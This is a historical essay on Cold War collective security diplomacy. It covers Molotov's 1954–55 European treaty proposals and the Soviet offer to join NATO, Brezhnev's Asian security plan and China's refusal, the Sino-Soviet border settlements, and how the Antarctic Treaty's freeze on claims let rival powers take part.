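Western governments formed their view before they had properly consulted one another. The US State Department had issued a statement by the afternoon of 1 April, while British translators were still at work. According to Hansard (1954), the British parliamentary record, a member of the House of Lords complained that the department had not waited for the allies. Lord Reading, a Foreign Office minister, told the house that NATO was a response to Soviet policy, not its cause, so Soviet membership would not by itself reassure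 anybody. He also noted that Moscow condemned Western groupings without mentioning its own treaties or the military formations in East Germany.

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, discussed the note in Paris on 7 April. According to an account of the minutes by Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, the members took it for propaganda aimed at Western opinion. The Italian representative objected that NATO acts only when all its members agree, so the Soviet Union could join, block any decision it disliked, and leave the alliance as ineffective as the United Nations. The Danish representative argued that NATO existed because the United Nations had failed to provide collective security, partly through Soviet abuse of the veto.

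Even a Soviet government that sincerely wanted peace would have opposed German rearmament, and as a member it could have used its veto to stop NATO from arranging it. In 1946 Moscow had been wary of a control body in which it expected to be outvoted, whereas Western governments now feared admitting a rival they could never outvote. Majority voting would have removed the veto, but it would also have let the other members decide how to use American forces, a power that Washington had been unwilling to give even the Security Council in 1945.

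According to VoxUkraine, Lord Ismay, NATO's secretary-general, asked whether the Soviet Union could share the treaty's commitment to personal freedom and a democratic way of life. He also asked whether it would open its economic, military and industrial position to the other members and let them question it closely, as they all did with one another. The second question was probably harder for Moscow, which had refused in the atomic talks to let international inspectors move freely around its territory. Even without special conditions, NATO membership would have required the Soviet Union to give up much of its secrecy.

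The note differed from a usual request for accession because Moscow could not join NATO simply by accepting its treaty. The treaty lets members invite another European state only if they all agree, so Moscow needed the consent of every government that the alliance protected against the Soviet Union.

The three Western governments replied on 7 May that Soviet membership would be incompatible with the alliance's democratic and defensive aims. According to Euromaidan Press, they called the idea "completely unreal" in their joint text. CVCE's *Reply from the French Government to the Soviet note* (1954) summarises the French version, which also rejected the general treaty, defended the Western groupings, and told Moscow to help remove the causes of division in Europe by letting the powers settle the Austrian and German questions.

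Western governments did not apply the democratic test as strictly as they stated it, since NATO already had an undemocratic member in Portugal. The objections about the veto and NATO's purpose were stronger, and Molotov himself expected Soviet membership to change the alliance's character. The American magazine Time had called the offer astonishing and described the proposed European treaty as a coalition ultimately aimed at pushing the United States out of Europe, the argument Molotov had hoped to counter.

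### From the French vote to the Warsaw Treaty

In July 1954, encouraged by the agreement that had just ended the war in Indochina, Moscow continued its campaign by adding economic cooperation to the draft treaty and proposing a conference of all European states and the United States, with China again as an observer. On 30 August the French National Assembly rejected the EDC by a large majority. This ended the plan for a European army, which Molotov had wanted to stop, before the two sides had signed any agreement on European security.

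The success lasted only weeks, and by late October the Western governments were concluding agreements in London and Paris to admit West Germany directly to NATO. This was arguably worse for Moscow than the EDC, which would have absorbed German soldiers into a European army. West Germany would now have its own forces and belong to the same alliance as the United States. The French vote had shown that a Soviet campaign could encourage opponents of a Western project, but it gave Moscow no say over what replaced it.

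On 13 November the Soviet government invited the United States and all of Europe to a security conference, to open in Moscow sixteen days later. The Western governments declined, saying the proposals contained nothing new, and only the Soviet Union and its allies attended. In a complaint preserved in a NATO (1955) document, the Soviet Union criticized Britain for staying away and for offering no collective security proposal of its own.

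NATO's ministers welcomed West Germany at a public session on 9 May 1955 (Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the United States Delegation at the North Atlantic Council*). Five days later the Soviet Union and seven East European states signed the Warsaw Treaty, a mutual-assistance pact with a joint military command. East Germany signed, but the others postponed deciding its part in the command, and its government was to state that a future united Germany would not be bound by the treaty.

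The Soviet Union continued to argue for collective security through two clauses of the Warsaw Treaty. The accession clause allowed any other state to join, whatever its social and political system, if the existing parties consented. The final article provided that the treaty would lapse on the day a general European collective security treaty entered into force. Roberts concludes that the pact's first purpose was political, to serve as a model for the wider treaty, and that it became a military counterpart to NATO only later.

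Moscow gave up little by including these clauses. No NATO member was likely to apply to join the Warsaw Treaty, and the expiry clause would take effect only if the West accepted the treaty that Moscow wanted. The Soviet Union also had separate mutual-assistance treaties with most of its allies, which would have survived the end of the new pact. The United States had no comparable set of treaties in Western Europe, so dissolving both alliances on the same day would have weakened the American position in Europe more than the Soviet one.

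The Austrian settlement was better evidence of Soviet flexibility. At Berlin Molotov had insisted on keeping a token force in Austria until the powers signed a German peace treaty. In February 1955 he said that Soviet troops could leave earlier if there were guarantees against another union between Austria and Germany. On a visit to Moscow in April, the Austrian chancellor promised permanent neutrality, and the four powers signed the Austrian State Treaty on 15 May. Moscow had given up a condition it had defended a year earlier and agreed to withdraw an army, although it had no communist state in Austria to lose.

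### The two Geneva offers of 1955

When the heads of the four governments met at Geneva in July, the Soviet delegation brought a revised treaty, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Proposal of the Soviet Delegation*. The United States could now be a full party, but the larger change was that the treaty had two stages. For the first two or three years, NATO and the Warsaw Treaty would remain in effect, their members would promise not to use force, and no state would increase its troops on the territory of other European states. After a further period, whose length the parties still had to agree on, the Warsaw Treaty, the Paris Agreements and the North Atlantic Treaty would all lapse.

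A Western government could have joined with few immediate concessions. But it would have committed itself in advance to ending NATO and the agreements that had brought West Germany into it. In the meantime, the freeze on troops abroad would have prevented American reinforcement, while the Soviet Union remained free to increase its forces at home. East Germany would have been an equal party from the first day, and the treaty would have set no date for German reunification.

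Western governments had reasons to do more than refuse again. An analysis prepared for the Eisenhower administration soon after the summit reported opinion polls from Britain, France, Italy and West Germany. In these polls, 38% of respondents favoured replacing NATO with a security system that included both the United States and the Soviet Union, 19% preferred NATO, and 43% had no opinion. The analysts concluded that NATO looked highly vulnerable. The figures give some support to the view that Moscow aimed its offers at the public in allied countries as much as at the governments.

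When the foreign ministers returned to Geneva in late October, the Western side presented a Treaty of Assurance. The signatories would renounce force, limit their arms and troops, and act together against aggression, even if the attacker was a member of NATO. In exchange the Soviet Union would have to agree to free elections throughout Germany, leading to reunification.

The Western governments would thus have kept their alliance, accepted some limits on their forces, and agreed to help the Soviet Union if one of their own allies attacked it. The Soviet Union would have given up East Germany, because hardly anyone expected the communists there to win a free election. It would also have risked all of Germany joining NATO, since the Western governments had said since 1952 that a united Germany should choose its own associations. In return, the treaty promised the Soviet Union protection against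 an attack from the West, but Moscow considered East Germany part of its defence against such an attack.

The Soviet text called for the Western governments to dissolve their alliance later, while the Western text called for Moscow to give up an ally at the start. Neither side could easily have taken back its concession if the rest of the bargain failed.

Molotov had instructions to retreat in steps. If the West rejected the treaty for all Europe, he could propose a pact for a smaller group, perhaps only the four powers and the two German states, with no deadline for ending the alliances. After that he could suggest a non-aggression treaty among the four powers, and finally a simple non-aggression agreement between NATO and the Warsaw Treaty. Each proposal would have required less of the West and changed less than the one before. The last would have left NATO intact with West Germany inside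 it, which suggests that the Soviet leadership could tolerate the alliance it had spent two years attacking.

The Soviet Union was less flexible over East Germany. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said on 2 November that the two sides had reached "a quite remarkable degree of parallel thinking" on European security. But the Western ministers would not separate the treaty from free elections in Germany. They reminded Molotov that in July the heads of government had endorsed such elections, in words he had suggested. Molotov replied that Europe now contained two German states with different social systems and proposed a joint council of their representatives.

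Molotov then flew home to ask for more freedom to negotiate. On 6 November he put a resolution to the Presidium, the party's ruling committee. It proposed that the two German states prepare elections as quickly as possible, that Germany be neutral, and that most foreign troops leave within three months. Khrushchev saw "many hidden dangers" in it. He argued that East Germans would say Moscow had betrayed them, and that the Soviet Union could tolerate the deadlock for another year. The rest of the leadership supported Khrushchev, and Molotov had to keep to his existing instructions.

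Khrushchev's refusal was not the only obstacle to an agreement. Molotov wanted a neutral Germany and told his colleagues that the West would have to repudiate the Paris Agreements, but the Western governments had never accepted compulsory neutrality. If the Presidium had approved Molotov's resolution, the ministers might have negotiated seriously for the first time in months, but they would still have had to settle whether a united Germany could join NATO.

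### How seriously did Moscow mean it?

Roberts argues that the campaign was a real attempt to end the Cold War in Europe. He believes Moscow was open to a radical compromise on Germany until the autumn of 1955, and that a more flexible Western response earlier might have strengthened Molotov against Khrushchev. Several Russian historians who have used the archives, among them Natalia Yegorova and Alexei Filitov, also find that the proposals were more than propaganda. The older consensus, as Roberts describes it, is that any such chance after Stalin's death was fleeting at best.

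His best evidence comes from remarks that were not meant for the West. In a statement prepared on 2 June 1953 for talks with the East German leaders, Malenkov called it a "profound error" to think that Moscow wanted German unity only for propaganda, and wrote that a united Germany would have to be a "bourgeois-democratic" state. He had no obvious reason to tell East German communists that they might lose their state if the talk of unity was only propaganda. But an uprising broke out in East Germany two weeks later, and at a party meeting in July Khrushchev denounced the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, for supposedly wanting to give the country up. After that, no senior figure could safely repeat what Malenkov had written.

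Vojtech Mastny and other historians doubt that the campaign was a genuine offer. Many of the same papers can support their view. In Molotov's first draft of the instructions for Berlin, the first aim was to exploit differences among the Western powers to disrupt the EDC and West German rearmament. The draft did not include the treaty. He added it the next day in a supplement, for use if the talks on Germany failed and to counter Western talk of security guarantees. Parts of the memorandum of 26 March also read like a plan to make the other side look bad.

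The Wilson Center's catalogue summary of that memorandum says that Molotov intended to disrupt the EDC and limit American influence in Europe, whereas Roberts's introduction to the same document says that Molotov did not rule out joining NATO under certain conditions. Roberts adds that the foreign ministry often promised the leadership a propaganda advantage, but that this did not make its proposals insincere. In a discussion of Roberts's biography of Molotov on H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, one reviewer warned against treating even Stalin's 1952 note on Germany as a serious offer.

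The two readings can be reconciled, because Molotov could want the treaty, expect the West to refuse it and plan to profit from the refusal. Nogee's "joker", a condition meant to provoke a refusal, does not quite describe the offer to join NATO, because Molotov removed the clause that the West disliked most from the draft treaty. The conditions about bases and troops fit the idea better, but they were hidden, and a joker has to be visible to provoke a refusal.

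The documents show that Molotov thought refusal likely, that he held back conditions the West would have disliked, and that he did not make American membership of the European treaty depend on Soviet membership of NATO. They also show that by November 1955 the Soviet leadership would not trade East Germany for a security treaty. They do not show what it would have done in April 1954 if the Western governments had agreed to talk. The Presidium discussed the instructions for Berlin on 7 and 15 January, but Roberts found no record of what its members said. The memorandum is also ambiguous evidence, because Molotov was trying to persuade Malenkov and Khrushchev and may have stressed whatever he thought would convince them.

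The missed opportunity Roberts describes is therefore possible, but its strongest form is hard to believe. To test Moscow properly, the Western governments would probably have had to suspend the EDC during negotiations, which would have given Molotov what he most wanted before he had conceded anything. Khrushchev had also attacked the idea of a neutral Germany as early as July 1953, well before the West rejected the treaty. Still, the Western governments would have lost little by asking Moscow in April 1954 what it would require of NATO. The Soviet Union later returned to the idea of a European security conference, and Leonid Brezhnev proposed a similar system for Asia in 1969.

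## 1969 to 1975: the Soviet plan for collective security in Asia and China's refusal

On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet border patrol on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. Soviet troops counter-attacked on 15 March but could not drive the Chinese off. Lüthi (2012), in *Restoring Chaos to History*, counts 91 Chinese casualties, including 30 dead, and more than 200 Soviet casualties, including at least 91 dead. On 7 June Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that the course of events required a system of collective security in Asia. One of its principles would be that existing frontiers were inviolable, and the Soviet Union had just fought China over one of them. China denounced the plan within weeks and was still denouncing it in 1975.

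Brezhnev gave Asia only one sentence of a long speech. Lüthi reads it as a call for a new alliance like the Warsaw Pact, because some members of that pact had refused to let Moscow use it against China. Brezhnev's words do not go that far, since he had just described collective security as the best replacement for existing military groupings. In July 1969, Jain's Times of India column *Problem of Asian Security. Russia Opposed to Alliance* reported that Soviet officials were anxious to deny wanting an alliance. Soviet diplomacy gives Lüthi's reading more support. In May, the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had toured India, Afghanistan and Pakistan to promote regional cooperation, and Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, warned him that Pakistan would not join any cooperation against China.

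### A plan without a treaty text

The Soviet Union never presented a full draft for other governments to sign. At the end of June 1969, according to the CIA's *The President's Daily Brief 30 June 1969* (1969), a Soviet foreign ministry official called the proposal "still no more than a general concept" and said a planning group was working on the details. Four years later, Schneider (1973), in *Das sowjetische kollektive Sicherheitssystem für Asien*, reviewed the Soviet statements and found no date or place for a conference and no settled view on permanent institutions. A Soviet lawyer had suggested in Tokyo that an Asian security council might give the larger nations permanent seats, but Schneider thought this was a trial balloon.

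Moscow offered a list of principles instead. Brezhnev set them out in a March 1972 speech to Soviet trade unionists, printed in his *Following Lenin's Course* (1975). States would renounce the use of force against each other, respect sovereignty and the inviolability of borders, stay out of each other's internal affairs, and develop economic and other cooperation on equal terms. Soviet writers later added each people's right to choose social and economic change and to use its own natural resources.

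Unlike Molotov's European draft of 1954, the list did not oblige members to help a victim of attack, so the plan was not collective security in the strict sense. Indian diplomats noticed this, and *Telegram from L.L Mehrotra, Charge d'Affaires in Beijing* (Mehrotra, 1975) relayed to New Delhi a long note by Mehrotra's embassy colleague Shyam Saran. Saran pointed out that the Helsinki Final Act, the European agreement that Moscow had begun to hold up as a model, contained rules of conduct but no guarantee that anybody would enforce them.

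A member would therefore have taken on few military duties. Its main concession would have been to accept what the principles confirmed. Jain expected a declaration in which governments promised to respect existing boundaries unless they changed them by mutual agreement, and he doubted that any country unhappy with its borders would sign.

### What the border principle would have cost China

In the nineteenth century tsarist Russia acquired about 1.5 million square kilometres under treaties with China, including those of Aigun (1858) and Peking (1860). The Chinese government called these treaties "unequal", meaning that Russia had imposed them by force, but it did not demand all the land back. According to Schneider, it claimed about 21,000 square kilometres, or 1.4% of that area. About 20,000 of these were in the Pamir mountains of Central Asia, and the remaining 1,000 consisted of about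 700 river islands near the Chinese bank.

Beijing cared more about the standing of the old treaties. *The New Balance in Asia*, a chapter of *Three and a Half Powers*, describes the position that Defence Minister Lin Biao implied in April 1969 and that Chinese negotiators later took in the border talks. China wanted a new boundary treaty, concluded between equals, that would declare the earlier ones unequal. The new line could mostly follow the old one, but China asked for minor changes where it believed the Soviet Union occupied more land than even the unequal treaties had given it.

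If China had declared existing frontiers inviolable, it would have weakened its case for changing its border with the Soviet Union. It would also have endorsed that border in front of the rest of Asia without getting the admission it wanted about how Russia had obtained the land. Jain expected an exception for changes made by mutual agreement, but Moscow could still have refused any change China requested. The principle would also have applied to China's disputed border with India, over which the two countries had fought in 1962.

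China would have received little in exchange. By 1972 the Soviet Union had built up some fifty divisions near the Chinese border, about eight of them in Mongolia, only a few hundred miles from Beijing. Chinese negotiators wanted the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from Mongolia and, as part of a long-term settlement, to pull its forces in Soviet Asia back to western Siberia. None of Brezhnev's principles would have required either step. A Soviet promise not to use force would have been worth something, but China would have had to rely on it while the divisions stayed in place.

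Moscow rejected the Chinese claims, arguing that the border had taken shape historically. Formally admitting that the treaties rested on force might have cast doubt on the Soviet title to everything east of the Ussuri, including Vladivostok, even if a new treaty confirmed the border. *The New Balance in Asia* adds that Moscow never publicly acknowledged how limited China's demands were, probably because doing so would have undermined its propaganda about the border.

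A without-prejudice clause might have let China join while keeping its view of the old treaties, but Schneider records no Soviet offer of one. He thought the Soviet Union wanted the plan above all as a defence against Chinese territorial claims, and such a clause would have made the plan useless for that purpose.

### Whether China was invited

Soviet statements at the time treated China as a possible member of the plan, although some later accounts state that it was excluded. On 3 August 1969 the government newspaper Izvestia included China among the states that could take part, though China would first have to change its policies a great deal. A 1970 Radio Free Europe bulletin, based on the monitoring of communist media, was titled *China Offered a Place in Brezhnev's Asian Security System*. In December 1972, according to Schneider, Brezhnev expressly invited China and denied that the plan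 was meant to contain it. Two weeks later the Soviet news agency TASS stated that China had the right to join.

China was formally welcome to join the Soviet plan from August 1969 at the latest. Jain observed that the Soviet government could safely pretend to welcome China because it did not expect China to join, and that Soviet writers were meanwhile comparing Mao Zedong to Hitler. Saran wrote that the scheme included China "theoretically" and that only the naive would have expected Beijing to agree.

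Accounts that say the plan excluded China describe its beginnings better than its stated terms. In the spring of 1969, Soviet leaders discussed regional security with China's neighbours while Soviet radio broadcasts in Chinese implied threats of nuclear war. Even after the Soviet Union explicitly invited China, there was no treaty for China to join. China could only have endorsed the plan's principles and negotiated the rest with a government that had already ruled out discussing the frontier.

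### How the plan changed

Saran divided the plan's history into three stages. In the first, the plan consisted of general principles, and he compared it to a Soviet-sponsored version of the 1955 Bandung conference of Asian and African states. Any government that took part would have tacitly recognised the Soviet Union as an Asian power. Brezhnev based the Soviet claim to be one on the fact that nearly two-thirds of the country's territory lay in Asia.

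After signing a treaty of friendship with India in August 1971, the Soviet Union began to present bilateral treaties as the "first bricks" of the system. It signed another with Iraq in April 1972. In June 1972 a Pravda commentator also recommended the Soviet treaty with Egypt as a model, but Moscow stopped citing it once the two governments fell out. Members of such a network would have had obligations to Moscow but not to one another, and Saran noted that this would have made the Soviet Union the sole guardian of Asian security.

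In the middle of 1975 the plan changed again. The Helsinki conference had just ended successfully, the United States had left Indochina, and Asian governments were proposing their own neutral or nuclear-free zones, including a plan by the Association of South-East Asian Nations (ASEAN) to neutralise its region. China applauded these schemes. According to Saran, Moscow had called ASEAN's aim "unrealistic" in 1972, but it now presented its own plan as a framework for all of them. Schneider's evidence suggests that the change began earlier than Saran thought, because Izvestia was already praising ASEAN's search for regional security in June 1972.

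Moscow also reduced what it expected of the United States. In 1969 Izvestia had linked Asian collective security to the closing of foreign bases, and by 1973 no Soviet statement had named the United States as a member. Dzirkals (1978) reports in *Soviet Policy Statements and Military Deployments in Northeast Asia* that by 1977 Soviet specialists were writing that existing alliances could continue beside the new system, as in Europe, and would dissolve only at a distant final stage. They also wrote that the great powers might jointly guarantee neutral zones. Neither Saran nor Dzirkals records any similar softening on frontiers.

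Opinions differed on how seriously Moscow took the plan. The CIA judged in June 1969 that Soviet leaders probably had no illusions about putting the system into effect and wanted to look more interested in Asian peace than China. Yokelson, Overholt and colleagues (1973), in *The United States and Pacific Asia in the Seventies*, presented evidence from Soviet diplomacy that Moscow took it far more seriously than many American analysts supposed. Both views may be right, as with Molotov's European proposals.

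### Why other Asian governments held back

India was the most important government Moscow might have persuaded, and it had its own quarrel with China. But in 1969 Jain advised caution. He thought the Soviet Union wanted to replace American influence in the region, and saw no reason for India to enter that contest once Washington had decided to leave Vietnam. If the plan failed, India would have damaged itself for nothing. He also doubted that any outside guarantee would help against a limited Chinese attack like the one in 1962, or against Chinese support for guerrillas.

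India became more receptive to the idea after its treaty with Moscow. In February 1973 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, spoke in favour of a collective solution to Asia's security problems. But when Brezhnev visited Delhi that November, her government did not publicly commit to the plan. Deng Xiaoping and the Chinese prime minister, Zhou Enlai, reportedly told Japanese visitors that they had expected Gandhi to give in and that her refusal showed she was "quite clever".

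Mehrotra explained India's reasoning in his covering letter. India could not oppose the plan merely because it was Soviet, and could not endorse it while it remained vague. If India rejected it outright, Moscow would be displeased and Beijing would take India for granted. If India showed it too much respect, China could more easily turn Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Nepal and Bangladesh against it. With the 1975 version, Moscow might also attach nuclear-free zones to the plan and so end up supporting Pakistan's proposal for one in South Asia, which India opposed.

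Governments further east worried more directly about China. Schneider reports that Thailand wanted to keep open the option of relations with Beijing and feared that Moscow and New Delhi would draw it into an encirclement of China. Burma avoided the subject out of regard for Beijing, and Nepal did not want to endanger its good relations with China. Indonesia thought the plan served only Soviet interests and preferred a neutral zone of South-East Asian states. Malaysia was friendlier, and its prime minister, Abdul Razak, told TASS in October 1972 that the Soviet idea resembled his own proposal for neutralising the region, except that his covered only the region's small countries. North Korea and North Vietnam, which needed both the Soviet Union and China, did not comment.

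Japan, like China, objected on territorial grounds. In July 1973 its prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, told a parliamentary committee that a peace treaty with the Soviet Union must come before any collective security system, and that the treaty required the Soviets to return four northern islands. The frontier principle therefore deterred the two Asian powers whose membership would have mattered most.

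Support came mainly from governments that depended on Moscow, such as Mongolia's, or owed it a great deal, such as Bangladesh's. Iran responded politely without taking sides. In August 1973 it agreed to promote a version of the plan that would include every country on the continent, which came close to making Chinese membership a condition. Other governments had much the same reason to wait, since joining would carry little risk if China joined too but would otherwise look like siding against it. Each refusal made China's description of the plan as an anti-Chinese bloc more accurate, because the remaining supporters were the states closest to Moscow.

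### The anti-hegemony clauses

China first responded with insults. In July 1969 the magazine Peking Review called the plan a tattered flag for an anti-Chinese military alliance and accused Moscow of salvaging it from the rubbish heap of John Foster Dulles, who had built American alliances in Asia in the 1950s. From 1972 China also had a principle to propose instead. In the Shanghai communiqué, issued at the end of President Nixon's visit, China and the United States declared that neither would seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region and that both opposed efforts by anyone else to establish it.

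China then put similar words into joint communiqués with Malaysia in 1974 and with the Philippines and Thailand in 1975. The parties opposed any attempt by a country or group of countries to establish hegemony or create spheres of influence anywhere in the world. A South-East Asian government gave up little by agreeing to this, because it took on no military obligation and the text did not name the Soviet Union.

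Everybody nonetheless knew that the clause referred to the Soviet Union, because Chinese propaganda used "hegemony" as another word for Soviet policy. Moscow would have seemed to accept the charge if it had accepted the clause, and Beijing could treat any objection as a confession. Saran saw that Moscow was using the same method when it cited China's rejection of collective security as proof that China opposed peace. Each government took a principle that sounded harmless and gave it a meaning that the other could not accept. These clauses resemble what Nogee called jokers, except that the unacceptable meaning was not written in the text.

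The argument became most serious over Japan. China insisted on an anti-hegemony clause in the peace treaty it was negotiating with Tokyo, which Saran thought would imply a virtual alliance against the Soviet Union. Japan hesitated for years before signing in August 1978. The treaty contained the clause, but also an article stating that the treaty did not affect either party's position regarding its relations with third countries. This article was a kind of without-prejudice clause. It allowed Tokyo to join in opposing hegemony without officially agreeing that the Soviet Union practised it, though Moscow still objected to the treaty.

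### Why China refused

China's opening to the United States cannot explain its first refusal, because the refusal came earlier. Four marshals whom Mao had asked to study China's foreign relations reported on 11 July 1969, a few days after the attack in Peking Review, and according to Lüthi they still advised opposing both superpowers. Saran thought that the Soviet plan, together with the border fighting, had helped push China towards a new foreign policy. Lüthi warns against seeing a deliberate strategy in that year's events, when the Cultural Revolution had wrecked China's foreign policy machinery and all three governments were improvising. Nixon's visit in 1972 probably mattered more for the later refusals, since China then had a better way to escape isolation than joining a Soviet scheme.

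Moscow made the proposal at a terrible time, three months after the fighting, and in the late summer of 1969 it gave China what amounted to an ultimatum to begin border talks by 13 September. But China still refused after the immediate danger had eased. NATO's *Sino-Soviet Relations* (1973), a set of papers by member governments, reports no serious tension on the frontier that year and few Chinese claims that an attack was imminent. By then Moscow had formally proposed a non-aggression treaty, which Beijing did not take up. Beijing's concern about the renewed campaign for Asian collective security was also contributing to a new round of polemics.

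The border principle explains why China could not simply have signed, but it is less convincing as the main reason for the refusal. The disputed area was small, and the Chinese attacks that Schneider quotes focus on encirclement and Soviet domination. China's response to the non-aggression offer also suggests that Moscow would have needed to do more than delete the words about frontiers, although the offer's detailed terms might change this conclusion.

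The evidence best supports the explanation that China refused the plan because the Soviet Union sponsored it. Between 1955 and 1960, while the two countries were still allies, Chinese leaders had themselves endorsed a peace pact for Asia. A joint communiqué of 1957 called for a system of collective peace and security to replace military groupings, and Soviet commentators later reminded Beijing of it. In the 1970s China again supported schemes for regional neutrality, provided that Moscow did not run them. Its attitude to regional security schemes thus changed with the Soviet Union's role in them. The comparison is imperfect, because the schemes for a neutral South-East Asia also differed from the Soviet plan in not affecting the Sino-Soviet border. Still, it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting a security system led by the government whose army it feared, even if the plan had omitted the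 border principle.

Dzirkals argued that the Soviet military build-up had undermined Moscow's diplomacy, because the other powers cited Soviet forces in the region as their reason for distrusting Moscow. The Soviet Union made no goodwill gesture on troops, even as it revised almost everything else in the plan.

### The border settlements of 1991 and 2004

The border talks that opened in Beijing on 20 October 1969 deadlocked at once and continued for years. They progressed only after the Soviet Union changed its wider policy towards China. In July 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced that Moscow was considering withdrawing a substantial part of its troops from Mongolia. He also accepted that the river border could follow the main shipping channel, which would put many of the disputed islands on the Chinese side.

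China and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on the eastern section of the border on 16 May 1991. It was based on the existing boundary treaties, and China dropped its 1969 demand that they be declared unequal. The Soviet Union gave up its claim to islands on the Chinese side of the main channel, including Zhenbao. The agreement left out a few areas where neither side would yield, chiefly the large island opposite the Russian city of Khabarovsk. China and Russia settled these in October 2004 by dividing the land roughly in half. Tajikistan had meanwhile inherited the Pamir dispute when it became independent, and China accepted a small part of the area it had sought there.

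China thus confirmed nearly the whole frontier that it would have had to call inviolable under the Soviet plan. It did so after obtaining territorial changes, in a treaty it had helped to write, and without having to recognise the Soviet Union as the organiser of Asian security.

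## 1959 to 1992: agreements that rivals did join

In August 1975, at a Helsinki conference the Soviet Union had wanted for years, the United States and West Germany accepted the principle of inviolable frontiers in Europe. China was still refusing to endorse a similar Soviet principle for Asia. The United States and the Soviet Union had already joined two treaties together, the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. China later acceded to both.

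All three agreements touched on claims that some of the parties would not give up. Rivals may have joined because the agreements required little of them, in which case low stakes explain their joining better than good drafting does. One test is whether the parties acted differently afterwards, but it is imperfect because nobody can observe what they would have done without an agreement.

### Who owned Antarctica

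In the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023). The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, where in 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The three countries did not agree on a name for the peninsula either. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* says the Argentines called it San Martín Land.

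The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims in Antarctica and recognised nobody else's, but each thought it had grounds for a claim. An American policy paper in the Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* called the potential American claims important and the Soviet one "tenuous", because it rested on a single Russian voyage of 1819 to 1821. But the paper warned that two years of extensive Soviet activity had given the Soviet Union a basis for claims that the Western powers might find legally difficult to refute. Each further season of Soviet research could strengthen that basis.

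The United States had first tried to settle the matter without the Soviet Union, opening talks in 1948 with the seven claimants on how to govern Antarctica. The Soviet government replied in June 1950 with a note to most of the governments involved, which the journal Polar Record translated as *The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950* (1950). The Soviet government cited the discoveries of Russian navigators and its own whaling fleets, and said it could not recognise as legal any decision on the Antarctic taken without it.

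Many American officials would still have preferred to leave the Soviet Union out. Deputy Defence Secretary Donald Quarles told the National Security Council that everybody would like to exclude it from the administration of Antarctica but agreed that they could not. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed sharing the administration with Moscow. The United States could also have announced a claim of its own before calling a conference, and the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* estimated how Moscow would respond. In May 1958 the United States invited eleven governments, including the Soviet one, without making a claim.

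### How Article IV works

The United Nations published the result as *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959). Article IV deals with the claims in two paragraphs. The first is a plain without-prejudice clause. Under it, a party that joins does not renounce any existing claim, or any "basis of claim" it may have, and does not prejudice its position on whether it recognises the claims of others.

The first paragraph alone would not have been enough. A claimant that tolerated a foreign station on its land might have weakened its title, so it would have had reason to protest or build a station nearby. The second paragraph removes this reason by providing that no act that takes place while the treaty is in force can serve as a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim. It also bars parties from making new claims or enlarging old ones.

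Australia could therefore tolerate Soviet stations in the territory it claimed, because the stations could not later count against its claim. Argentina, Britain and Chile each kept a full claim to the same land without admitting that the others had any right to it. The United States and the Soviet Union could still refuse to recognise any claim while keeping whatever rights their expeditions had earned before the treaty. Both gave up the option of announcing a claim while the treaty lasted, but each knew that the other could not announce one either.

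The idea of a freeze came from the Chilean lawyer Julio Escudero, who suggested it in 1948 and was one of the three men who signed the treaty for Chile eleven years later. The superpowers took some time to see that they agreed. Over lunch at the Soviet embassy in May 1959, the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, and the American negotiator, Paul Daniels, discussed what both considered a misunderstanding about the draft article on claims. Daniels's record, the Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), describes the Russians as impressed by how similar the two positions were.

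The two governments took longer to agree on who else could join. For the conference that October, the Department of State instructed its delegation to refuse accession by states outside the United Nations and its specialised agencies, and by countries with "a merely political interest" in Antarctica. The final text lets any member of the United Nations accede, while any other state needs the consent of every party with a vote. A newspaper report of 2 December 1959, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, described the restriction to full United Nations members as a Soviet success. West Germany belonged to several specialised agencies and East Germany to none, so the American proposal would have let only West Germany join. The final text kept both out until they joined the United Nations in the 1970s.

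Countries with only a political interest can thus become parties, but under Article IX a state that accedes can vote only while it carries out substantial research in Antarctica. Measures also require the approval of every voting party, so no government had to fear being outvoted, as Moscow had in the atomic talks of 1946.

The United States treated the seven claimants and the Soviet Union as essential parties and would not sign the Antarctic Treaty without them. The treaty required all twelve signatories to ratify before it took effect, so any one of them could block it. It entered into force only in June 1961, when Argentina, Australia and Chile deposited their ratifications on the same day.

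### Did the Antarctic Treaty change anything?

The objection is largely right for the superpowers, which had few military interests in Antarctica and no armies or weapons factories there to give up. The treaty bans bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but lets soldiers and military equipment support research or other peaceful work. The United States had insisted on this exception because its expeditions depended on military support.

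Moscow could accept open inspection in Antarctica because the stakes were low and it had few secrets to protect there. Article VII gives observers free access at any time to all areas of the continent, including every station and any ship or aircraft unloading there. Parties may also inspect from the air. Menshikov told Daniels that he foresaw no major difficulties with this provision. In the same year, Soviet negotiators in Geneva were disputing how far foreign inspectors could go in checking a nuclear test ban on Soviet territory. American observers visited Soviet stations under the treaty in the 1963–64 season.

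The United States did make one concession it had resisted. According to *Cold Calculations*, a history of the treaty's nuclear provisions, no country opposed making Antarctica an atom-free zone more strongly than the United States, which wanted to keep the right to use "peaceful nuclear explosions" there. Countries in the southern hemisphere feared the effects on their own populations and pressed Washington to give way. Article V prohibits all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste in Antarctica, although neither ban was on the American delegation's list of essential terms.

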